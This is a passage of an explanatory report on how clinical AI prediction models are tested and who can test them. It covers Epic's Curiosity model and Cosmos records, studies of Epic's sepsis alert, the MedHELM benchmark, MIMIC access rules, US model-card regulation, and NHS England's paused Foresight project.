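| Total | 78 | 54 | 2 | 22 |

Epic tells customers that Curiosity beat purpose-built models in a majority of the 78 cases, and it did win 54. But 30 of those wins came against weak competition. In the 12 single-visit tasks, Curiosity was compared with a simple rule that repeats events from the patient's past. In the 18 tasks on similar diseases, the purpose-built models scored between 0.44 and 0.61, which is close to guessing. They had learned from a broad mix of patients but were tested on telling apart people with, for example, pancreatic cancer and an inflamed gallbladder. On the other 48 tasks, Curiosity won 24, tied 2 and lost 22.

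That is still a strong result for a model not trained for any of the tasks. AUROC may also understate its performance on rare diseases. On a second measure, which puts more weight on whether the patients flagged as high-risk actually fall ill, Curiosity scored highest on all six first-diagnosis tasks and all five flare-up tasks.

The losses matter most to a hospital with one specific question. Among patients treated for high cholesterol, Curiosity scored 0.809 for predicting a heart attack within a year, and the purpose-built model scored 0.855. Waxler and colleagues could not explain why Curiosity did worse on all eight of these tasks. It was also less accurate at predicting the actual values of four blood tests.

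Epic says Curiosity could help reveal emerging pancreatic cancer. The model scored 0.818 for the disease, but every patient in the test eventually received one of nine diagnoses of the liver, pancreas or gallbladder, so the score does not measure how well the model would find pancreatic cancer among ordinary patients. Some early warnings may also have come from tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected the disease.

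### Does it take 118 million patients?

Curiosity's performance improved with size. On predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, the versions with 62 million, 119 million and one billion parameters scored 0.706, 0.723 and 0.770. Only the smallest scored below the purpose-built model, which scored 0.718.

Waxler and colleagues' results don't show how much of the gain came from the number of patients. The bigger models also had far more computing time, and the largest went through the training records about 12 times. Waxler and colleagues did not report how a model trained on, say, 10 million patients would do. The results are therefore weaker evidence for concentration than they first appear, even though only a company with an enormous collection could train the largest model.

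The 2026 paper weakens the argument further. In 2025 Epic's researchers estimated that training on about 1,000 codes per parameter made the best use of computing power. After improving the training software and revising how they coded the records, they lowered the estimate to about 75. At that rate, a model with one billion parameters needs 75 billion codes, or the records of about 45 million patients. No single hospital has that many patients, but the latest training collection has more than four times as many.

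### The November 2026 model

Curiosity-0826-4B has 4.3 billion parameters. Its data cover 191 million patients, 49 million of them children, and now include blood pressure, weight and recorded deaths. Nagarathnam and colleagues report a score of 0.799 for predicting 30-day readmission, up from 0.772 for the older model in the same test. The average error in predicting length of stay fell only from 2.85 to 2.77 days, and the score for predicting a first asthma diagnosis got slightly worse.

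The biggest gains were on blood tests, where errors fell by 18% to 46%. If the errors in the 2025 paper fell by that much, Curiosity would beat the earlier purpose-built models on all four tests. Part of the improvement may come from sorting results into 30 bands instead of ten, which separates a slightly high result from a dangerous one.

The model also predicted recorded deaths among hospital inpatients, with scores of 0.916 to 0.942. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their premises but can miss deaths at home, so the data may list some dead patients as survivors. A model trained on such data could underestimate the risk of death for patients sent home to die.

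Results for children varied. The model was worse at predicting sickle cell crises in children than in adults, and its readmission score for newborns was only 0.718. Nagarathnam and colleagues say that several gaps must be closed before the model can be used in routine care. They also warn that it cannot show what would happen if a doctor changed a patient's treatment. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker people, so the outcomes it simulates after a strong drug may look bad even if the drug helps.

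### Who may work in Cosmos

According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, direct access is limited to people who are affiliated with a participating organisation and approved by it. Access "cannot be purchased", whereas a developer with $10 million can buy journal articles from Wiley. The rule lets a small health system that uses Epic study the same data as a famous one, but it shuts out rich companies, start-ups, and universities whose hospitals use another company's software.

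Researchers at member organisations have fairly generous access. Advocate Health (2026), a US hospital group, announced in February that its researchers could use Cosmos free of charge. For an hourly fee, its data specialists will write programs for them, working entirely inside the Cosmos environment. Epic's *Cosmos Publications* lists 177 journal articles from 58 organisations. Most of the studies published by August 2025 described diseases or the results of care rather than testing predictions.

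Since February 2026, researchers at member organisations have also been able to use Curiosity. Epic provides a virtual lab for trying out new uses, with tools for viewing the simulated futures. The company says it will evaluate each clinical use separately before adding it to doctors' everyday software.

Membership gives researchers much of what an auditor needs. They can query the model and compare its forecasts with what happened to the patients. They can also avoid testing the model on patients in its training data, because Epic knows who those patients are. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain*, discussed below, excluded them. Users of commercial legal tools or general chatbots cannot make these checks.

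### Who has tested Curiosity

Most of the published evidence comes from Epic and its partners. The 2025 paper has 19 authors, 12 from Epic, five from Microsoft and two from Yale. One of the Yale researchers, Daniella Meeker, was also affiliated with Cosmos's governing council. The November 2026 paper has 11 authors from Epic and six from Stanford, Yale, New York University, the University of California San Diego and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The outside researchers bring expertise, but they evaluated the model jointly with the company that made it.

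*Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*, a 2026 preprint, examines one of the uses that Epic proposed when it launched the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight* reports that Epic's examples included deciding whether to admit a patient with abdominal pain. The preprint sampled 3,000 of 150,030 eligible adults whom emergency departments had sent home with abdominal pain in 2022. It tested whether Curiosity could predict when they would need further care over the next 30 days, and how serious it would be.

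The two Epic papers and the preprint all used records from Cosmos. Epic's researchers split the patients at random, so the same hospitals and years appear in both the training and the test data. A model can learn one hospital group's habits, such as how soon it discharges patients or which code it prefers for a vague complaint, and this will improve its results in this kind of test. External validation at hospitals outside Cosmos would remove that advantage, but nobody appears to have published such a test of Curiosity.

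Epic's access rules make it hard to test its model on records from outside the training data. Only staff at hospitals that contribute to that data may use the model, so a hospital outside Cosmos has suitable records for the test but no access to the model. Delphi-2M's developers, who built a similar model on British data, were able to test theirs on Danish records.

Cosmos members could test Epic's latest model more rigorously within the present rules in two ways. Its training data end on 16 April 2025, so members could test it on later events to see whether it keeps up as medical practice changes. They could also test it at a health system that joined Cosmos after Epic had fixed the training data. Tougher tests matter because Epic's sepsis alert did much worse in an outside hospital test than the company had reported, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic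 AI Systems* (2026).

Privacy is a good reason to keep the records inside Cosmos, but a weaker reason to keep the model there. Epic (2026) says that its model, Curiosity, contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers cannot extract patient data by querying it. If so, Epic could let an outside hospital run the model on the hospital's own patients with little privacy risk to the people whose records are in Cosmos. If Epic is less sure, outside experts should test the claim, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

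### De-identification and information blocking

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, limits what hospitals and their contractors may do with identifiable records but not with properly de-identified ones, so hospitals can contribute de-identified records without asking patients. A contractor such as Epic may de-identify a hospital's records only if their contract allows it.

The law recognises two methods of de-identifying health records. Under "safe harbor", the holder removes 18 kinds of detail, including names, record numbers and any date more precise than a year, and must not know of a way to identify people from what remains. Under "expert determination", a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small and documents the reasons.

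Curiosity's timelines depend on dates. Nagarathnam and colleagues describe exact birth times for some newborns and deaths recorded to the day, which safe harbor does not allow, so Epic presumably relies on an expert instead. That would make the expert's analysis an important protection for patients, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bans information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban applies to hospitals, companies such as Epic that sell certified record software, and networks that exchange records. It has exceptions, including for privacy and security. Software companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

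This law helps patients obtain their own records and send them to an app or another hospital. It covers identifiable records, so it does not give outsiders access to Cosmos. De-identifying a record frees Epic from HIPAA's limits and also puts the copy outside the ban on information blocking. To build a comparable collection, a start-up would need the agreement of one hospital or one patient at a time.

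### Particle Health and Texas

Epic also faces antitrust claims over how it uses its position in record software. Particle Health, a start-up that helps other companies obtain patient records, sued it in federal court in New York in September 2024. According to MedCity News' *Judge Advances Particle Health’s Antitrust Lawsuit Against Epic* (2025), Particle alleges that Epic used its influence over Carequality, a network for exchanging records, to cut off Particle's access and hold back competition in "payer platforms", which supply patient records to health insurers. Particle also contends that Epic controls access to the health data of nearly 94% of Americans, according to PYMNTS.

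On 5 September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald let part of the case continue. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that the surviving claims accuse Epic of monopolisation, attempted monopolisation, using its power in one market to gain power in another, and interfering with Particle's contracts. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. MLex's *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed* (2025) adds that Particle still has to show that Epic gained its market power wilfully.

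Epic denies wrongdoing and says it acted to protect patients' privacy. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*) that the judge had dismissed most of Particle's claims and had called the corrective plan that Carequality imposed on Particle "entirely reasonable". The judge's comment on the plan supports Epic's defence by suggesting there were real grounds for concern about how Particle handled records, but it does not settle whether Epic also used those concerns to weaken a competitor.

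The two sides then argued over how much evidence to exchange. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit* reports that Epic wanted to begin with a few narrow subjects and expected the claims to fail after that, while Particle accused Epic of stalling. There appears to have been no ruling on the surviving claims by early December 2026.

In a lawsuit over patient privacy, Epic accused SelfRx, a company that helps people manage chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 patient records for financial gain. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped its claims in June and that SelfRx says it does not know who took the records. The case shows that the danger Epic cites is real and that it can be hard to trace who is responsible.

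Texas sued Epic in December 2025. In *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*, Landi (2025) reports that the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, accuses the company of monopolising the market for record software and restricting parents' access to their children's data. This case also appears undecided.

Neither suit would open Cosmos, since both concern record software and access to individual patients' records. But Particle claims that Epic used its power in record software to expand into a neighbouring market, and a rival developer of prediction models might try to argue the same. Epic could reply that hospitals join Cosmos by choice and may also supply their records to other developers. US antitrust law also rarely forces a company to share what it has built with competitors.

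## Who can test a hospital model: the Epic sepsis alert and benchmarks on closed records

Nobody appears to have tested Epic's Curiosity model on records from outside Cosmos, but hospitals have repeatedly tested an older Epic product, which warns staff about sepsis, on their own patients. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Early treatment improves the odds of survival, but the first symptoms are vague.

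### The 2021 test

Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and checked the formula on 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them were using the model.

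One of those customers was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. In a study published in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021, its researchers compared the scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model sorted patients correctly 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

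Those percentages are scores of 0.63 and 0.76 to 0.83 on the AUROC, the ranking measure that Epic's researchers also used for Curiosity. Suppose two of six patients on a ward develop sepsis. The model gave those two scores of 7 and 3, and gave the other four 1, 2, 5 and 8. Pairing each sepsis patient with each of the others gives eight pairs. The patient who scored 7 ranks above three of the four others, and the patient who scored 3 ranks above two. The model ranks five of the eight pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.625, which is close to Michigan's result. Random guessing would get four pairs right on average.

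A hospital must also choose the score that triggers an alert. Michigan used 6. On the imaginary ward, that threshold would alert staff to one patient with sepsis and one without it (the patient who scored 8), but not to the sepsis patient who scored 3.

For every 1,000 real hospital stays, the figures worked out like this:

- About 66 stays involved sepsis.
- The software raised an alert in 181 stays, or 18%.
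- About 22 of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.
- It raised no alert for the other 44 sepsis patients, or 67%.

Staff would therefore have had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. If they had gone back to the bedside every time a score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to check 109 patients for each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

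Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

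### Epic's reply

Epic said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, it added that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients who might have sepsis. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms.

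This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which compares patients' scores without a threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases.

According to TechTarget, Epic also argued that the alert would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same 183 patients, 7% of the sepsis cases, to show how little the alert added. Both readings leave out the other patients who got antibiotics late. Of the 1,709 patients whom the alert missed, 60% got antibiotics in time, so about 680 did not. Adding the 183 gives roughly 870 patients with late antibiotics, and the alert flagged about one in five of them. There were about 38 stays with an alert for each of these flagged patients.

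Epic denied that the model was secret, pointing out that hospital administrators could see the full formula and customers could read accuracy figures on its UserWeb site, but people who were not customers could see neither. The Michigan researchers had complained of an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents that no independent expert had reviewed.

### What later tests found

Other hospitals that tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model got AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals helps explain the range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more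 patients with several illnesses.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes how another Michigan team tested whether the model gave doctors any new information. The team examined 77,000 adult patients and restricted the scores to earlier and earlier points in the stay. With every score included, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already concerned about sepsis, such as test orders and antibiotics.

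Epic answered that the study had used the old version. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that the company started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage, and each hospital can train it on its own past records.

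Two large studies of version 2 came out in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan, and ran the old model in the background for comparison. Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 study. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, then ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing doctors the scores.

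| Who tested | Version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic | 2 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues, three definitions of sepsis | 2 | 0.85–0.94 |

Outside tests supported Epic's figures for version 2, which performed better than version 1 at all four health systems. False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

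The high scores also need careful interpretation. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. At Michigan, the test excluded the 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within their first hour, before they had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage.

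The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### A second set of records

The Michigan researchers did not need Epic to provide test data or approve their questions, because their hospital ran the software and treated the patients, so it had both the scores and the outcomes. Epic could dispute Michigan's definition of sepsis, but it could not withdraw from the study. In law, by contrast, Vals AI publishes a vendor's score only with the vendor's consent.

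The widespread use of Epic's software made the 2026 test easier. Four health systems calculated the same scores, applied the same definition and pooled their results without exchanging patient data. This is an argument for concentration, at least where customers keep their own records. A researcher with outcome data but no access to Epic's software could not have run the same test.

The arrangement also has weaknesses. Testing depends on hospitals that employ data scientists, which small ones often don't. It is also slow. The Michigan paper appeared three years after the release of version 1, and the four-system test appeared more than three years after the release of version 2. A bad result doesn't oblige anyone to act. In August 2025 Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 and that more than 100 were still using version 1.

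Local training makes testing harder still, because a hospital that trains version 2 on its own patients gets a model that no other hospital has tested. All four systems in the 2026 study had trained it locally, so their results don't show how the model performs as Epic supplies it. In an editorial published alongside the 2021 study, writers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente had warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models. Developers, they said, would then have to publish more about performance or share code and data on request.

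### MedHELM: 37 tests, 14 of them private

The sepsis studies each examined one product, whereas benchmarks compare many models on the same tasks. Few medical benchmarks use real records. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care did so. Models scored about 99% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but these are tidier than patient files, which may contain contradictions and local shorthand.

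MedHELM is Stanford's attempt to test language models on ordinary medical work. Twenty-nine clinicians helped draw up a list of 121 tasks, from suggesting a diagnosis to scheduling staff, and the team matched tests to every group of tasks. The final version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), appeared in Nature Medicine and includes 37 tests. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* documentation explains the three levels of access they fall into.

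| Access | Tests | Who can rerun them |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 16 | Anyone |
| Gated | 7 | Researchers whom the data's holder has approved |
| Private | 14 | Authorised staff of the organisation that holds the records |

More than half the tests therefore require permission, and outsiders cannot run 14 of them at all. The preprint had 35 tests, and the team added two public ones before publication.

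MedHELM's Stanford team kept the 14 data sets private to protect patients, comply with regulations and keep the material out of training data. Many of the new tests cover work that had no benchmark before, such as sorting referrals, and the team built them with Stanford's hospital system. A developer who wants a score submits a model through MedHELM's public code site, and the team runs it in a secure environment and posts the result. Evaluating one model on all the tests cost between $805 and $1,850 at 2025 prices.

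Private tests work well against contamination because a model can't have memorised questions that never left the hospital, provided that it is also tested where its maker can't keep the data. By comparison, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page shows each model's result on each of 1,000 public exam questions, and marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate good models from better ones. Private tests also let the team see whether a model that does well on public questions does equally well on new ones.

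Models scored lowest on administrative tasks, averaging 0.53 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes. The Stanford team suggests that the models may not have seen this kind of administrative data in training. That is plausible, but the tests may simply be harder. One of the worst results was for assigning billing codes, a test that uses restricted-access records from another hospital.

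Keeping a test private also makes its errors harder to find. When the Stanford team checked the reference answers in five tests that it had adapted from existing data, it found faults in more than 5% of the answers in two of the tests. In one, some reference summaries of X-ray and scan reports contained facts from the patient's file that the AI models had never received. The errors did not change the rankings. Approved researchers can get that data and look for more errors, but only Stanford can look for them in its private tests.

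The grading is hard to check for the same reason. A jury of three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) grades the 13 tests that need written answers, and all three are also among the nine models being tested. On a sample of 56 answers, the jury's agreement with practising clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was slightly higher than the 0.43 between the clinicians themselves, though such a small sample leaves wide uncertainty. All 56 answers came from two public tests, which the team chose partly because public data made the comparison easier. Outsiders cannot check whether the jury is equally reliable on the private tests. Changing the jury's membership made little difference to the results, which is somewhat reassuring.

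*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of model leaderboards, notes that MedHELM's private data limit how well others can reproduce it. The Stanford team proposes creating synthetic records that resemble the private ones. A second hospital could also use Stanford's published code to build the same tests from its own files. Its scores would not match Stanford's exactly, but a similar ranking of the models would be stronger evidence than rerunning the same questions. The four health systems in the sepsis study did much the same, applying a shared definition to their separate records.

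### MIMIC and commercial models

Most researchers have no hospital of their own, so they usually use MIMIC, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepare and maintain it. The paper that introduced MIMIC-IV, the latest major version, had more than 1,500 citations by May 2025.

The data are free, but MIT requires each user to take three steps:

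1. Complete a training course in research on human subjects.
2. Obtain approval as a credentialed user of PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes the data.
3. Sign a data use agreement.

Under the PhysioNet licence, users may not share their access and may use the data only for scientific research. A start-up therefore can't freely use MIMIC to build a commercial product. According to PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), anyone who creates a data set or model from MIMIC should also treat it as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the same terms. These rules protect patients, since even de-identified records contain a lot of detail and a trained model may reproduce some of it.

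The rules make it harder for researchers to test commercial models, because testing normally means sending the model the records. In April 2023, PhysioNet told users in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* that their agreement forbids sending the data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API. It suggested using GPT models through Microsoft's Azure service instead, after opting out of human review.

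The current guidance, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), is more cautious and strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must verify that it doesn't keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service may still log or cache what it receives. It no longer recommends any service and tells researchers to avoid those whose practices they can't fully verify.

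A university group can easily follow this advice with an open-weight model, which it can download. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are available only as services, so a group that wants to test them on MIMIC has to negotiate privacy terms and then trust the company to keep them. Large hospitals already have such agreements for their own patients' data, but small research groups may not. This makes independent testing hardest for the models that doctors are most likely to use.

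MIMIC can't replace a hospital's own records in an audit of a product like the sepsis alert. It has patients' outcomes but not the scores Epic's software would have given them, and only Epic's customers have access to the formula for calculating those scores.

A gated data set protects against contamination better than a public test but less well than a private one. Thousands of approved people can repeat a result on MIMIC, which makes errors easier to find. But any of them could leak a record by pasting it into a chatbot that keeps its users' data, and the leak might go unnoticed.

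### The rule on AI "model cards"

US regulators have also tried to make developers tell hospitals more about predictive tools. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review.

In January 2024 ONC published a rule known as HTI-1. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that it covers tools which derive relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. The sepsis alert fits that description. A developer doesn't have to put such tools in its certified software, but if it does, it must give users information about them, which people in the industry call a model card. HIMSS's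 *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, lists the main items, which were due by 31 December 2024:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- what the tool produces, what it is for and what it should not be used for
- a description of the training and test data
- whether it uses data on patients' demographics, social circumstances or health assessments

A card like this would have been useful in 2018. If it had listed billing codes as the source of Epic's sepsis cases, hospitals could have spotted the weakness before they switched the alert on. But the card might also have repeated Epic's own accuracy figures, because the rule doesn't require an independent test. The rule gives the information to users of the software, and customers could already see much of it on Epic's UserWeb.

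ONC's proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

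The first reason is weak because the cards had been compulsory for only about a year when ONC made the proposal, which is little time to show results. It may also be the wrong standard, because a hospital committee deciding whether to buy a tool could use a model card even if busy doctors never open one, and so could a researcher planning a test like Michigan's. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC on 27 February 2026, the day the comment period closed.

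The disclosure requirement would end as soon as a final rule took effect, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. Until then, it remains in force. ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed. If the requirement ends, hospitals could still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but a small hospital that depends on one company for all its records would have little power to insist on it.

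## Public holders of health records: England's Foresight and the Delphi-2M model

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis alert because they held their own patients' records. NHS England, a single public body, holds records on almost the whole population of England, and it sells no prediction model whose sales a bad result could hurt. Researchers used those records to train a model called Foresight. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' organisations objected, and nobody outside the research team appears to have seen an accuracy figure. Delphi-2M was trained on far fewer people, all volunteers, but its developers tested it on the records of 1.9 million Danes before publishing it in September 2025.

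### Training inside a secure data environment

NHS England keeps the records in a secure data environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse data but not take them away. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers apply with a stated purpose, and NHS England signs a data sharing agreement with their institutions.
2. NHS England replaces names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code for each patient.
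3. The researchers log in remotely and run their programs inside the system.
4. When they want to take out a result, such as a table, staff first check that it reveals nothing about an individual.

The Foresight team came from University College London and King's College London. They started from Llama 2, Meta's openly released language model, according to Ball (2025) in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*. Like Epic's Curiosity, Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. It was trained on over 10 billion events from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023, or roughly 175 events per person, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

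Richard Dobson, one of the lead researchers, called Foresight's data "broad but shallow" (King's College London, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, 2025). They included admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, but no doctors' notes or scans. Their breadth made them attractive, because a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 570 of Foresight's records, but in only about four of the 400,000 that Delphi-2M was trained on.

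### A permission for pandemic research

Foresight's legal basis dates from 2020, when the government allowed the NHS to collect records from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) to deal with Covid-19. The resulting dataset holds the coded GP history of every patient in England who had not opted out of sharing GP records. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity, led a group of universities that had permission to use it for research on Covid and heart disease.

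The group's agreement with NHS England covered many studies, and Foresight began under it in 2023. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) describes how a board at HDR UK's own data centre approved the studies one by one. It is a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, from medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records.

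According to the news site DESIblitz, NHS England also claimed that data protection law did not apply because the records were anonymised. That claim is hard to defend. Under ICO guidance, records are still personal data after a code replaces the name, because the other details can identify someone.

medConfidential's example is a mother whose children's dates of birth can be worked out from her maternity records. About 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day. Suppose 800 of them have another child, and those births fall evenly across five years. On average, 0.4 other women would then share both of a given mother's dates, so there is roughly a two in three chance that nobody does. A third child would make her almost certainly unique. Anyone who knew the birthdays and could search the data would find the rest of her history. Only approved researchers can log in, which makes such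 a search unlikely, but the records remain personal data.

It is harder to say whether Foresight was pandemic research. The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), state that the data were available only for research related to Covid, and the team tested predictions of "direct and indirect" Covid outcomes. But the launch announcement mostly described predicting heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses in general. Covid delayed so much treatment that almost any illness could count as an indirect outcome. A permission this broad limits researchers only if someone independent checks each study, and NHS England's independent advisers had not reviewed Foresight.

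### The doctors' objection

The British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) have a joint committee on GP computing. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that the committee did not know anyone had used the pandemic records to train an AI model. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. On 4 June 2025 the RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, and NHS England paused the work.

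NHS England replied, correctly, that a group representing GPs had already seen the agreement. But according to minutes quoted by medConfidential, the group discussed it in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight existed. The GPs' representatives had therefore considered an agreement for pandemic heart research, not a plan to train a large AI model.

NHS England also stopped HDR UK's centre from approving its own studies. In June 2025, NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data examined the studies the centre had approved but not yet started. According to medConfidential, the group initially declined to support most of them. This is the best evidence that the problem went beyond one project.

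Critics could build this case because NHS England is a public body. It publishes its advisers' minutes and a register of data uses, and a member of the House of Lords could ask which projects had not been independently reviewed. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025) records the minister's answer, which described the agreement with the universities. Epic does not have to answer such questions about Cosmos.

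When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The ICO appears to have published no report on the case. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile account, says the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was responsible for the data, and that it accepted NHS England's assurance that Foresight was a Covid project.

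### Was the pause right?

In 2026 the government issued a new direction that allows wider use of the pandemic GP records, but Foresight was still on hold late in the year. The researchers released a preprint about it in August. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions and run initial evaluations before the pause, but had not yet asked to export any results.

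The case for the pause is that GPs handed over records for a stated purpose, and they may refuse in the next emergency if NHS England lets the records be used for other things. Patients can also withdraw. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which the minister blamed on mistrust of Palantir, the US company that supplies an NHS data platform. That is about one patient in a thousand, and Foresight was not the cause. But a model whose main advantage is covering everyone loses some of that advantage if many people who distrust the state opt out. NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to the pandemic records, which medConfidential accepts for real Covid research but not for anything wider.

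One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre wanted the study to name a single goal and use only the data that goal required. That limit would suit a conventional study, but a general model is useful because doctors can ask it many different questions.

One drawback of the pause was that it stopped testing as well as training. The data and the model were already under "strict NHS control", according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, and nobody has reported a leak. Without exported results, outsiders can't tell whether Foresight predicts well, or whether it does worse for some ethnic groups. NHS England could have stopped further training and still let staff check and release the existing accuracy figures.

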